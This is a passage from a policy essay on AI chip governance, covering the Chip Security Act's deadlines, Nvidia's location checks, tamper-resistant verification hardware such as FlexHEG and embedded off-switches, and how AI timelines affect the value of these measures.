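Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said of the measures, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. As a cosponsor,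 Foster also has an interest in the measures being seen as feasible.

Nvidia's announcement two weeks later is better evidence, since a company is unlikely to require customers to use a tool it considers unworkable. The association could still be right about chips whose owners are trying to hide them, because Fleet Intelligence has shown only that tracking is feasible when owners cooperate.

The bill's best route into law was the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to their version, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. A Chinese embassy spokesman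 condemned the plan and warned of damage to global supply chains.

A measure in a draft defence bill can still be dropped before the bill becomes law. The previous year, Congress considered adding the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chip companies serve US customers before selling AI chips to China, but the final act left it out. The White House had reportedly opposed it after Nvidia protested, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025).

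Nvidia's position became much weaker in November 2026. Its board reportedly forced chief executive Jensen Huang to resign, then reinstated him 11 days later. *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Kress took direct charge of export compliance in the meantime. The board also set up a committee to oversee it.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at stopping Chinese companies from getting around export controls by using chips remotely in other countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rule addresses the rental problem that location checks can't solve, so the two measures complement each other.

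By early December the bill had the support it needed in Congress. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. The same day, Huang acknowledged to Scott's committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

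As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, though Bloomberg reported that it could appear within days. Enactment in December looked likely, but some risk remained. The Trump administration had loosened other chip restrictions. The House's version of the defence bill also included a voter-eligibility measure, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and that measure could cause a dispute unrelated to chips.

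The Chip Security Act is a poor guide to how easily other chip policies will pass, because the scandal discredited its main corporate opponent in the month before the decision. Few bills have that advantage, though this one had a good chance anyway because senators had planned to include it since July.

### The deadlines

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is a reasonable guide to the deadlines. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, so they may have changed these deadlines too. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text at length and compares it with the May 2025 version.

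Under the March text, the Commerce Department has one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. In the same year, it must write a rule on when companies must report possible diversion or tampering. It then has until the end of the second year to assess stronger mechanisms. If it finds any appropriate, it may require them up to two years after completing the assessment.

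The table applies both sets of deadlines to a law enacted in December 2026. This date is a reasonable assumption because the president signed the previous defence act on 18 December, according to the White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025).

| Step | Deadline in the May 2025 version | Deadline in the March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a first mechanism on exported chips | June 2027 (180 days) | December 2027 (1 year) |
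| Commerce issues the rule on reporting | June 2027 (180 days) | December 2027 (1 year) |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | December 2027 (1 year) | December 2028 (2 years) |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | December 2029 (up to 2 years after the assessment) | December 2030 (up to 2 years after the assessment) |

The committee's March version is also weaker because it lets Commerce decline to require stronger mechanisms that it finds appropriate, whereas the May 2025 version obliged Commerce to require them.

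Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, complains that some of these deadlines are longer than her AI timelines. She writes of a first requirement in December 2027, "I don't know if we'd survive." She suspects that industry pressure made the deadlines longer. But she also notes that they are only the latest dates allowed. Nothing in the passages she quotes stops Commerce from requiring location checks in the spring of 2027, and she urges Americans to press it to move early.

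The March text of the Chip Security Act calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so the first requirement can't depend on a chip that nobody has designed yet. Nvidia's software already exists, and the network of servers is cheap. Writing the rule is the slow part. Commerce has to decide which chips and countries to cover, and consult three other departments about the mechanism and the public about reporting. It issued its November rule on remote access within days of the scandal, so it can move fast under political pressure. Without that pressure, an agency that has a year to write a rule will often use all of it or run late.

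The stronger mechanisms are unlikely to be ready much before their deadline. If they require new circuits, and chip companies wait for the assessment before starting work, the first compliant chips would arrive between December 2030 and December 2031, based on CSIS's figure of two to three years for a major design change. Companies could start earlier, but they have little reason to spend money on a feature that Commerce may never require.

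### What the law leaves to the Commerce Department

Even if the bill passes, location checks may not become compulsory. The March text counts several measures as chip security mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce could meet the first deadline with inspections or statements from the companies that own the chips. A location check using timed signals is the toughest of the options Newsroom America describes.

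Rehman worries that periodic inspections would be easy to defeat, because an owner who knows the schedule can move chips before the inspectors arrive. She wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. Combining inspections with timed signals would be better than using either alone, because the signals can cover every connected chip at little cost and inspectors can visit the sites where chips don't respond.

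The reporting rule could make the signals more useful. Companies would have to tell the government whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This would partly solve the problem of silent chips, because an owner who leaves a chip disconnected for months would have to account for it. Under a weaker rule, the government would need evidence of smuggling before it could ask.

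The March text allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but doesn't require it to. Rehman thinks the record should be mandatory because it could later help to verify a treaty. For transformative AI, this may be the most valuable option in the bill, because governments that wanted to limit large training runs would need to know where the chips were, and they could not easily reconstruct years of sales and transfers in a crisis.

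The law also wouldn't cover much of the world's AI compute. It covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it wouldn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, where the leading American developers do much of their training, or to chips made and used in China. On a strict reading, it also wouldn't apply to chips already installed abroad unless somebody moved or resold them.

That last gap would shrink quickly if sales keep growing. Suppose that the stock of AI compute outside the United States triples every year, as the world's total did in 2025, that all the growth comes from chips under the law, and that owners retire no old chips. The share of the foreign stock sold since the rule began is then:

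share after n years = 1 − (1/3)ⁿ

A rule that began in December 2027 would cover two-thirds of the foreign stock by December 2028 and almost nine-tenths a year later. If the stock only doubled each year, it would cover one-half and then three-quarters. These figures are upper limits, because Chinese chips will supply some of the growth. They are also shares of computing power, so a larger share of individual chips would remain uncovered. Those older chips would matter less for the largest training runs but could still be useful to a smuggler.

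### Which arrival dates it helps with

If transformative AI arrives before the end of 2027, the Chip Security Act will probably have almost no effect. Nvidia's own requirement might cover some chips by then, but a developer training a model in 2027 would mostly use chips it already had. Even an early rule from Commerce would have only a few months to affect who has how much compute.

The act could matter if advanced AI arrives between 2028 and 2030. During those years, location checks, or inspections in their place, would cover a growing share of exported chips and make large-scale smuggling harder. The benefit would start small and accumulate, because smugglers who fail to get chips in 2028 would also lack those chips in 2029 and 2030. Stronger mechanisms would come too late for nearly all of this period.

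If advanced AI arrives after 2030, both parts of the act could be in force. Location checks would have had several years to work, and records of where chips are could support a wider agreement. The checks' effect on smuggling might be past its peak by then, since China would have had longer to build its own chips.

Forecasters would therefore give very different odds that the first requirement will come in time. The AI Futures Project's November forecast for top-expert-dominating AI implies about a 50% chance that a requirement beginning in December 2027 would be too late. Toby Ord's March forecast gave about a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within three years, which implies a more than 90% chance that the requirement would take effect first. The forecasts' different milestones explain only part of the gap.

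The extra six months that Congress gave Commerce are also a bigger loss if the timeline is short. Ord gives a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, which averages two percentage points per half-year. The AI Futures Project's midpoint of 50% before 2028, spread evenly over the roughly 13 months that remained, comes to about 23 points for the second half of 2027. The delay from June to December is therefore minor on Ord's forecast, but on the shorter one it covers some of the likeliest months, although a check that had just begun would have done little good in them.

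The Chip Security Act also gives a realistic lead time for an easy mechanism. The bill took 19 months after its introduction to get close to enactment, and Commerce may take another 12 to impose the first requirement. That is more than two and a half years for a mechanism that is mostly software, costs little and had support from both parties. A similar campaign that began in January 2027 would produce its first requirement in the second half of 2029, and that estimate allows no time for developing new hardware.

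Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 or 2029 would therefore do better to work on the rule Commerce must write in 2027 than to campaign for another law. Persuading Commerce to choose timed signals backed by surprise inspections, and to act in June instead of December, could improve coverage within that timeline. The assessment due in December 2028 matters mainly to people who think transformative AI has a good chance of arriving after 2030.

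## Tamper-resistant hardware and the time it takes to replace old chips

A location check can catch a smuggler who cannot extract a chip's secret key. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would be harder to police, because each government would have to rely on chips in the other's possession, and both have laboratories that can take a chip apart. Hardware that can withstand a government with such a laboratory would take much longer to develop and deploy than tracking software. Based on published estimates, if serious work began in December 2026, this hardware would be on enough chips to matter between the end of 2029 and the end of 2038. The earliest date is for add-on devices that still depend on inspections.

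### Why rivals need tamper resistance

Major states are reluctant to restrict their own AI industries without proof that their competitors are doing the same. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, explain why this proof is hard to get. States could open their data centres and training records to each other, but this would expose military and commercial secrets and might speed up the race by giving competitors technology. A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether a state had kept its promise, but there may be no inspector that all the major powers would trust. They propose instead putting a small device beside each AI chip that would check the chip's work and release only a conclusion, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation.

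Verification results are worthless if the chip's owner can forge them. Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but these chips must resist their owner, who may have physical access to them for years. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against owners with a state's resources as an open problem for hardware-enabled mechanisms.

How much protection the device needs depends on how the owner might cheat. CNAS's 2024 report distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert cheat wants to stay in the agreement while secretly breaking it, so a tamper-evident device is enough of a deterrent as long as inspectors can visit and look for traces of tampering. It won't deter an open cheat, who doesn't care about being noticed. For example, a government that has decided to leave a treaty could strip the devices from its chips and begin a huge training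 run the same month.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore sets a higher standard for promises about the future. If someone tampers with the device, it should permanently disable the AI chip before anyone can use the chip without it. Ansari argues for settling for tamper evidence because of the cost of rewiring thousands of chips one at a time. That argument is strongest against secret cheating and less reassuring about a state that no longer minds leaving traces.

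Even perfect hardware wouldn't bind a major power forever, because any state that can make its own AI chips could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without the device, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. They also accept that simpler methods might be enough if the most important states trusted each other more. The case for the most secure hardware is therefore strongest when trust is low, which is also when states would find it hardest to agree on a design.

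### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which first described it, required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even for someone skilled at physical tampering. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) expressed confidence that some version would work, but left open whether it could be secure enough without making the chips much worse value for money. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues expected that early versions might have to compromise on security.

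FlexHEG has two parts. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, and it holds a secret key for signing statements about them. The secure enclosure is a protective case around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. One enclosure could hold several AI chips or a whole rack.

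Suppose that a treaty limits the computation in any one training run. A developer could show that it had complied as follows:

1. While the model trains, each guarantee processor counts the operations that its AI chip performs.
2. The guarantee processors exchange encrypted and signed messages, and add up their counts without counting anything twice.
3. They compare the total with the limit and sign a statement that the run stayed below it.
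4. The developer sends the statement to other governments, which can check the signature but learn nothing about the model, the data or the exact total.

The developer could also account for the rest of its chips' time, to show that it had not carried out a second, secret run on them. Governments that wanted enforcement as well as proof could load rules into the guarantee processor, such as a rule that a very large run can't start without approval from several states. The processor could also block the chip unless its owner installed an update about every three months, so that governments could change the rules.

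The enclosure has to protect the secret key. If its sensors detect an attempt to break in, it wipes the key, and it may also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. The enclosure can instead derive the key from the electrical properties of a fine mesh in its wall, so that cutting the mesh destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key might take seconds, which would be too slow to stop some attacks.

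Enclosures of this kind have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In April 2025, four devices on sale from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although somebody had broken an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. AI chips are harder to protect because they give off a lot of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure without leaving an opening for a probe.

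A chip manufacturer could build FlexHEG into its products, or another company could retrofit it. The retrofit could go in a spare slot inside the server or in the network card, which handles traffic between servers and already contains a programmable processor. Data-centre operators can swap in network cards from different makers, as Amazon does in some of its Nvidia systems, so using the network card might require less help from the main chip company. But an attacker can detach an added part more easily than one inside the chip, and someone could divert chips before the retrofit.

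Petrie and Aarne guess that operators might tolerate an extra 1–2% in cost under normal conditions, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. It isn't known whether FlexHEG can meet those limits. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much performance an AI chip loses when all its traffic passes through another processor.

### Trusting the design

A rival also has to believe that the designers left no back door. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. It suggests that states could review an open design together or create a new one jointly. If states could not cooperate that closely, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock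 unless both processors gave the same output. Duplicating the parts might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

The enclosure is harder for states to agree on than the processor. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a processor's logic is correct, but they rely much more on experience and testing to judge physical defences. Aarne and Petrie therefore think states may need to design the enclosure together from scratch.

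Production needs checking too. If inspectors take apart a random fraction p of the finished devices, and an attacker has slipped n compromised ones into the supply, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors sample one device in 1,000, they have a 1% chance of catching a batch of 10 compromised devices, a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000, and a 95% chance of catching a batch of 3,000. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence for a treaty on large training runs, where a cheat would need thousands of compromised chips, but a poor one against the theft of a trained model, which might take only one compromised chip.

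### Security blocks inside the chip

The other approach spreads the protection throughout the AI chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into future generations of chips. Each block controls circuitry that the chip can't work without and separately checks for permission to operate.

A block starts with a limited usage allowance, which falls as the chip computes. To renew it, the block needs a new licence with a valid digital signature, which it checks against a key wired permanently into the chip. If the allowance runs out, the block shuts off the circuitry it controls and the chip starts to produce errors. The design lets whoever issues the licences limit how much a chip computes, but unlike FlexHEG, it can't show what the chip was working on.

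Ansari reports that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. He thinks this figure is optimistic, because the blocks would also need defences against attackers who measure their power use or disrupt them with sudden changes in voltage. Makers of bank cards and payment terminals have found that such defences take up a lot of space.

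Because there are thousands of blocks, an attacker who defeats one gains very little. But the blocks are spread across the chip's surface without a sealed case to protect them. FlexHEG puts its defences in one place, which lets engineers make them stronger but makes a single failure more serious. A manufacturer could combine the two designs, though this would require even more development.

Manufacturers can build security blocks only into new chips, so the blocks don't make existing chips harder to tamper with.

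### What exists so far

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the furthest from ready. He puts six mechanisms at the core of a treaty and rates four of them as needing research and development, by which he means that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The four are on-chip metering, FlexHEG-style statements, off-switches and proof of training, in which a developer saves snapshots of a model as it trains so that an inspector can rerun parts of the process.

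The other two are physical inspections, which are possible now, and controls on the chip supply chain, which are partly in force. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely heavily on these two. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari notes that chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

FlexHEG's developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. These measurements can help identify what kind of work a chip is doing, and they are hard to fake without altering the hardware. But a power monitor is still far from a processor that reads a chip's traffic inside a case that a state can't open.

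By early 2026 this work appeared to have stalled. A forecaster who reviewed the field at the time found no active FlexHEG projects, and blamed the cost of hardware security and the lack of customers who would pay for it. Two start-ups were working on related parts. Tamper Sec was developing physical protection that operators could retrofit to existing servers, and Earendil a way to destroy hardware instantly if someone tampered with it. There was little public information about how secure either product was.

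There is little public evidence of a restart. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. Since then, Nvidia's new tracking requirement and the Chip Security Act have brought money and attention to chip governance, but mostly to location checks.

Software has moved faster because it has paying customers. AI companies want to protect their models from theft, and cloud customers want to keep their data private, so chip companies already sell processors with protected areas. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have used these areas to create signed records of how a developer trained a model. The records would be useful to a domestic regulator, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that they would be secure against a sophisticated owner with unlimited physical access to the chips.

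A treaty might not have to wait for new chips. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that operators could retrofit to existing AI hardware, in principle using parts already on sale. Confidential data would never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would make sure the devices were installed and wired correctly, but wouldn't need to look inside the chips.

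This replaces a hard engineering problem with a diplomatic one, since rival states would have to let guards or inspectors into their most sensitive data centres. It also lowers V(t), the value of having a mechanism in force, for tamper-proof hardware. If an inspected retrofit could verify compliance with most of a treaty, tamper-proof hardware would be worth only what it added beyond that.

### Published lead times

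The published lead times differ partly because they cover different stages. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to 4 years of technical effort. That estimate covers only development. Ansari adds another 4 years for the mechanisms to spread widely enough, a figure he also credits to CNAS. The two stages total 5.5 to 8 years, which he rounds to "6 to 8+ years".

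The forecaster who found that FlexHEG had stalled used a longer estimate from the same CNAS report, 4 to 8 years to develop fully tamper-proof hardware. The forecaster subtracted a year for progress since 2024 and added 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centres. The total was 6 to 12 years, which put wide deployment around 2032 to 2037. Tamper-evident retrofits with inspections would take 3 to 8 years and arrive around 2029 to 2033.

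Both readings of CNAS can be right if they refer to different standards of security. CNAS recommended starting with firmware, then making chips tamper-evident, and working towards tamper-proof chips over later generations. Under that plan, a first version secure enough for some uses would take 18 months, and the best protection against an openly hostile owner would take 8 years. But CNAS's summary mentions tamper-proofing alongside the 18-month figure, so CNAS may have been more optimistic than the forecaster's reading implies. The 18-month figure also depends on leading chip companies doing the work, and so far outsiders have done most of it.

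Petrie and Aarne estimated a lead time of 3.7 to 7.9 years for FlexHEG built into new chips. They allowed 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, which they call a rough estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules. They added 2.7 to 3.9 years because Epoch AI's data on past Nvidia chips suggested that an old generation remains useful for frontier AI development for that long after its successor's launch.

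The table restarts each estimate in December 2026, which makes the forecaster's dates most of a year later. This assumes that little happened in the meantime.

| Source | Mechanism | What the estimate includes | Lead time | Dates from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Adequate hardware security | Development only | 1.5–4 years | June 2028 to December 2030 |
| Forecaster, early 2026 | Tamper-evident retrofits with inspections | Development and installation | 3–8 years | December 2029 to December 2034 |
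| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new chips | Design changes and displacement of old chips at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 years | August 2030 to October 2034 |
| Ansari | On-chip mechanisms for a treaty | Development and wide deployment | 5.5–8 years | June 2032 to December 2034 |
| Forecaster, early 2026 | Fully tamper-proof hardware | Development and replacement of chips in major data centres | 6–12 years | December 2032 to December 2038 |

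Three of the four estimates that include deployment end in late 2034. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ansari and the forecaster both relied on CNAS, and Onni Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and FlexHEG. Nobody has yet taken a mechanism of this kind from design to wide use, so the estimates can't be checked against a track record.

Only the earliest dates in two estimates fall before the end of 2030. To meet the first, developers would have to finish a tamper-evident device within a year, and operators would have to install it within two more. To meet the second, every leading chip company would have to change its designs within a year. Both are possible in an emergency, but neither closely matches how the industry was behaving in late 2026.

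The start date may also be optimistic. Petrie and Aarne count from when a manufacturer is actively working on the mechanism. If chip companies wait for the Commerce Department's study and the first compliant chips arrive between December 2030 and December 2031, adding the 2.7 to 3.9 years for displacement gives a date between August 2033 and October 2035. The forecaster separately allowed about one more year for companies that wait for a policy before they begin. A treaty would also need time for rivals to agree on a design, which none of the figures in the table includes.

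In April 2025, FlexHEG designers Petrie and Aarne hoped to have a version ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They expected companies to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and thought developers might still be using that hardware when transformative AI arrived several years later. Because so little of FlexHEG existed by April 2026, it will almost certainly miss the 2027 target, and most of those data centres will open without it.

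AI might shorten the wait. Petrie and colleagues imagine using AI software engineers to write the verification software and other AIs to look for flaws in it. AI could probably speed up chip design too. It would help less with manufacturing, testing enclosures against physical attack, or installing millions of devices. If AI transforms research before 2030, as some people expect, the AI that could finish this work quickly may arrive only shortly before the mechanism is needed.

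### How fast new chips displace old ones

The growth of the total stock largely determines how long deployment takes, as with exported chips under the Chip Security Act. Suppose that the world's installed AI computing power doubles every d months, that every new chip has the mechanism from a certain date, and that all the old chips stay in use. After m months, the share supplied by new chips is:

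share of new chips = 1 − 2^(−m/d)

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 7.6 months. The table compares that rate with two slower ones.

| Growth in the stock | Doubling time | Share after 1 year | Share after 2 years | Share after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 7.6 months | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| Doubles each year | 12 months | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
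| Doubles every two years | 24 months | 29% | 50% | 65% |

If growth continued at the 2025 rate, new chips would supply 90% of the world's AI compute in about 25 months, which makes the deployment estimates of 3 to 5 years look long. However, this calculation assumes that every manufacturer adopts the mechanism on the same day. Companies actually redesign their chips on different schedules, and they keep selling old designs alongside new ones for a while. Chips from a country outside the agreement would never count towards coverage. Scrapping old chips would shorten the time by raising the share of compute that new ones supply.

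The forecaster assumed that the stock of chips would grow by 65% a year and calculated that new chips would match the entire old stock after about 17 months. The forecaster's final estimate was 3 to 5 years, to allow for slower production, delivery and installation.

Rapid growth may also end before the new hardware is ready. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the trend can continue past 2030, because AI would begin to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A secure chip that first ships in 2031 might therefore arrive when the stock takes two years to double. It would then need more than six and a half years to make up 90% of the stock, over three times as long as at the 2025 growth rate. The same chip would spread much faster if it shipped in 2028, which is a reason to start early even for someone who expects transformative AI well after 2030.

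### The old chips still exist

Many old chips can remain even when new ones supply most of the world's AI compute. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the stock doubles every year, it will reach 640 million by the end of 2030. If every chip made after that had a perfect mechanism, protected chips would supply 87.5% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2033, but the unprotected chips would still equal 640 million H100s, or 32 times everything sold by the end of 2025.

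Faster growth makes this problem worse. If the stock tripled each year, coverage at the end of 2033 would be 96%, but the unprotected chips would equal nearly 5 billion H100s. Such growth may be physically impossible, but the same pattern holds at lower rates. Faster growth before the mechanism arrives leaves more unprotected compute in use, even though its share of the total then falls sooner.

A small part of the remainder might be enough for a dangerous training run. In the slower example, a state that hid one-thousandth of the old compute would have the equivalent of 640,000 H100s. The largest developers in 2026 train on clusters of more than 100,000 chips, though many of those chips are more powerful than an H100. For a treaty meant to prevent any dangerous run, 87.5% coverage could therefore provide much less than 87.5% of the full benefit until somebody deals with the old chips.

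Old chips eventually wear out or cost too much to run, but strong demand can keep them in use for longer. In May 2026, CNAS reported that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier. Rental prices normally fall as more efficient chips come onto the market. The higher price meant owners had little reason to throw their H100s away, but it isn't evidence that developers still want them for their largest training runs, since customers may be renting them to run finished models.

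Aarne and Petrie are less worried about the old chips that remain in use, because they think governance only needs to keep up with the most advanced AI. Better algorithms let a developer do more with old chips, but they also help developers who have far more new ones. The leading developers would stay ahead, so they could use their AI to defend against anything built on the old chips.

Their argument is fairly convincing for threats such as cyberattacks, where a stronger defender can protect others. It is much less convincing if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, for example with an AI that humans can't control. In that case, someone else having a larger computer doesn't help. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach that level each year, a stockpile of old chips becomes twice as useful for reaching it each year. Training across several sites could also make the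 stockpile easier to hide. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although those models are small by frontier standards.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of old data-centre chips. Governments would use chipmakers' sales records to find the chips, register them and inspect a random selection. They might also recall some for retrofitting. Most of the chips belong to a fairly small number of multinational companies, so a census could probably find nearly all of them. It would be much harder to prove that no government had a secret data centre, especially if governments could force companies to falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie hope to reduce the missing compute to about the level available from consumer graphics cards. They would probably exempt those cards, because anyone collecting enough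 of them for a large cluster would attract attention.

Existing chips could be registered and retrofitted before a tamper-proof chip is ready. Petrie and colleagues recommend research on seals and camera systems that would make chips already in data centres tamper-evident. A register would be even cheaper, and the Commerce Department could start one for exported chips under the Chip Security Act. Both measures would still be useful if better hardware arrived later, because even a perfect chip that shipped in 2031 would not secure the hundreds of millions made before it.

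## Whether chip policy is easier to win if AI arrives later

Registers, retrofits and tamper-resistant chips will all stay rare unless governments require them. AI arriving later could raise or lower A(t), the chance of adoption in the formula for expected value. A campaign with ten years has more opportunities to persuade governments than one with three, but the United States and its allies can set rules for most of the world's AI chips only while their companies make most of them. By 2040, these governments might be much more willing to act but control far less of the supply.

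### Early and late arrival compared

*AGI timelines in governance* (Campos, 2022) compared a world where AGI arrives before about 2030 with one where it arrives later. Campos gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrived early, with a strong effect being something like forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models from outside networks during training. He thought the US government would do this only with strong public support, which would probably take more than seven years to build. He also gave a 60% chance that compute supply would still be centralised when AGI arrived, which would let governments work through a few suppliers.

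Campos thought that if AI arrived later, working with national governments was probably more promising. But he also gave a 90% chance that there would be more compute suppliers in that case, counting only firms with over 1% of their market. More suppliers would make it harder to govern AI through chip companies.

A reader pointed out that hardware mechanisms are a poor fit if AI arrives early, because they take years to develop, mandate and spread. The reader also noted that compute governance usually needs governments, so centralised compute is not much of an advantage in a world where national policy achieves little. Campos replied that monitoring large training runs doesn't require new hardware, and that international coordination depends on a few people in each government more than on public opinion. He agreed that substantial changes to hardware would probably take a long time.

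Congress was close to enacting the Chip Security Act within four years of Campos's essay, which is faster than his reasoning suggests. But the act's location check falls far short of what he called a strong measure, so the act isn't a clear counterexample. Campos also thought governments were most ambitious on subjects that voters and the media ignore. Chip tracking may fit that pattern better than a limit on training would. If so, the act's progress is weak evidence of how soon Congress would pass such a limit.

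### The argument that chip policy won't matter much on any timeline

A critic of US chip policy argued more broadly in 2025 that if AI takes off soon, it is too late for policies on chip factories and power stations to affect who has the chips, because they take most of a decade to work. If AI develops gradually, perhaps adding 1–5% a year to economic growth by 2030, he wrote, it will spread around the world long before any country gains a decisive advantage from making the chips, so the outcome will depend on who uses AI most.

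His case for the gradual world relied on ordinary economics. Chips are capital, so they tend to go where they earn the most. Export controls and location checks make smuggling more expensive but don't end it, much as sanctions have failed to keep Russian oil off the market. Cheap power can also make up for worse chips. Chips that are a quarter as efficient can still be worth running if electricity costs less than a quarter as much. The gains from AI also go to whoever uses it, so if Chinese companies are allowed to automate their factories with American AI and American companies are not, China gets the growth even though the chips are elsewhere.

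Someone who works on chip export policy objected that the essay had left out the case where AI arrives between 2025 and 2035. They argued that controls could matter a great deal in that case, because China could probably catch up a lot in chipmaking after 2035 but was much less likely to do so before then. Forecasts differ on whether AI is more likely than not to arrive in that period. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gave a roughly 73% chance of arrival by the end of 2035, and Halstead's August forecast gave a little over 80% for the automated coder. Toby Ord gave only about 40%, but for a more demanding milestone.

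The same person argued that controls don't have to be perfect. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China and their models were equally good, it could still run ten times as many AI agents. Sanctions on Russian oil had been widely evaded, yet Russia was still selling its oil for about $15–20 a barrel less than the international benchmark.

In another reply, a researcher who had studied Chinese chipmaking said that a ban on selling AI chips affects the buyer's AI within about one to two years. This is because buyers would otherwise have taken 6–12 months to get and install the chips, and another 6–18 months to develop a model on them. A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer to affect AI. One that began in 2025 would start to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect AI models around 2030.

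This researcher also thought the chip industry was more concentrated than the comparison with oil suggested. TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, Nvidia sold about 90% of data-centre AI chips, and ASML made every machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. China's main lithography company still had almost no market share after 23 years.

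The critic conceded that the choice between short and long timelines was too simple, that export controls on chips probably matter, and that they had already kept Chinese companies from getting large amounts of compute. He also agreed that chips, unlike barrels of oil, are not interchangeable, because a buyer can't fully check a chip for hidden back doors and so cares which country it came from.

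He still doubted that policy on chip production would matter, and thought Chinese investment would overwhelm Western production if takeoff came after 2035. He pointed out that a ban on machines that first affects AI in 2030 would not help people who expect the decisive events by 2029 or 2030. He thought that in the shortest timelines the world would most need cooperation to prevent a loss of control, and that fights over hardware would make cooperation harder. He wanted people to say much more explicitly how a chip policy's impact depends on when AI arrives.

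### How much of this applies to mechanisms on chips

The critic was writing about policies on where companies make chips and who may buy them, which are usually meant to keep the United States ahead of China. His argument applies only partly to hardware-enabled mechanisms, because many of them are meant to let governments verify a limit on AI training, including a limit on their own companies.

His point about short timelines applies to tamper-resistant hardware, but much less to location checks.

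His point about long timelines mostly doesn't apply. The countries that use AI best may gain the most from it, but that doesn't help a government find out whether a rival is secretly training a dangerous model.

The economics of leakage does carry over. Buyers will pay extra for a chip that nobody else can switch off. The critic's concession about back doors supports this, because a Chinese buyer has good reason to distrust an American chip with a built-in licence check. Leaks are tolerable if the aim is to slow a competitor, because making chips more expensive still helps, but they are much more serious for a treaty meant to prevent every dangerous training run.

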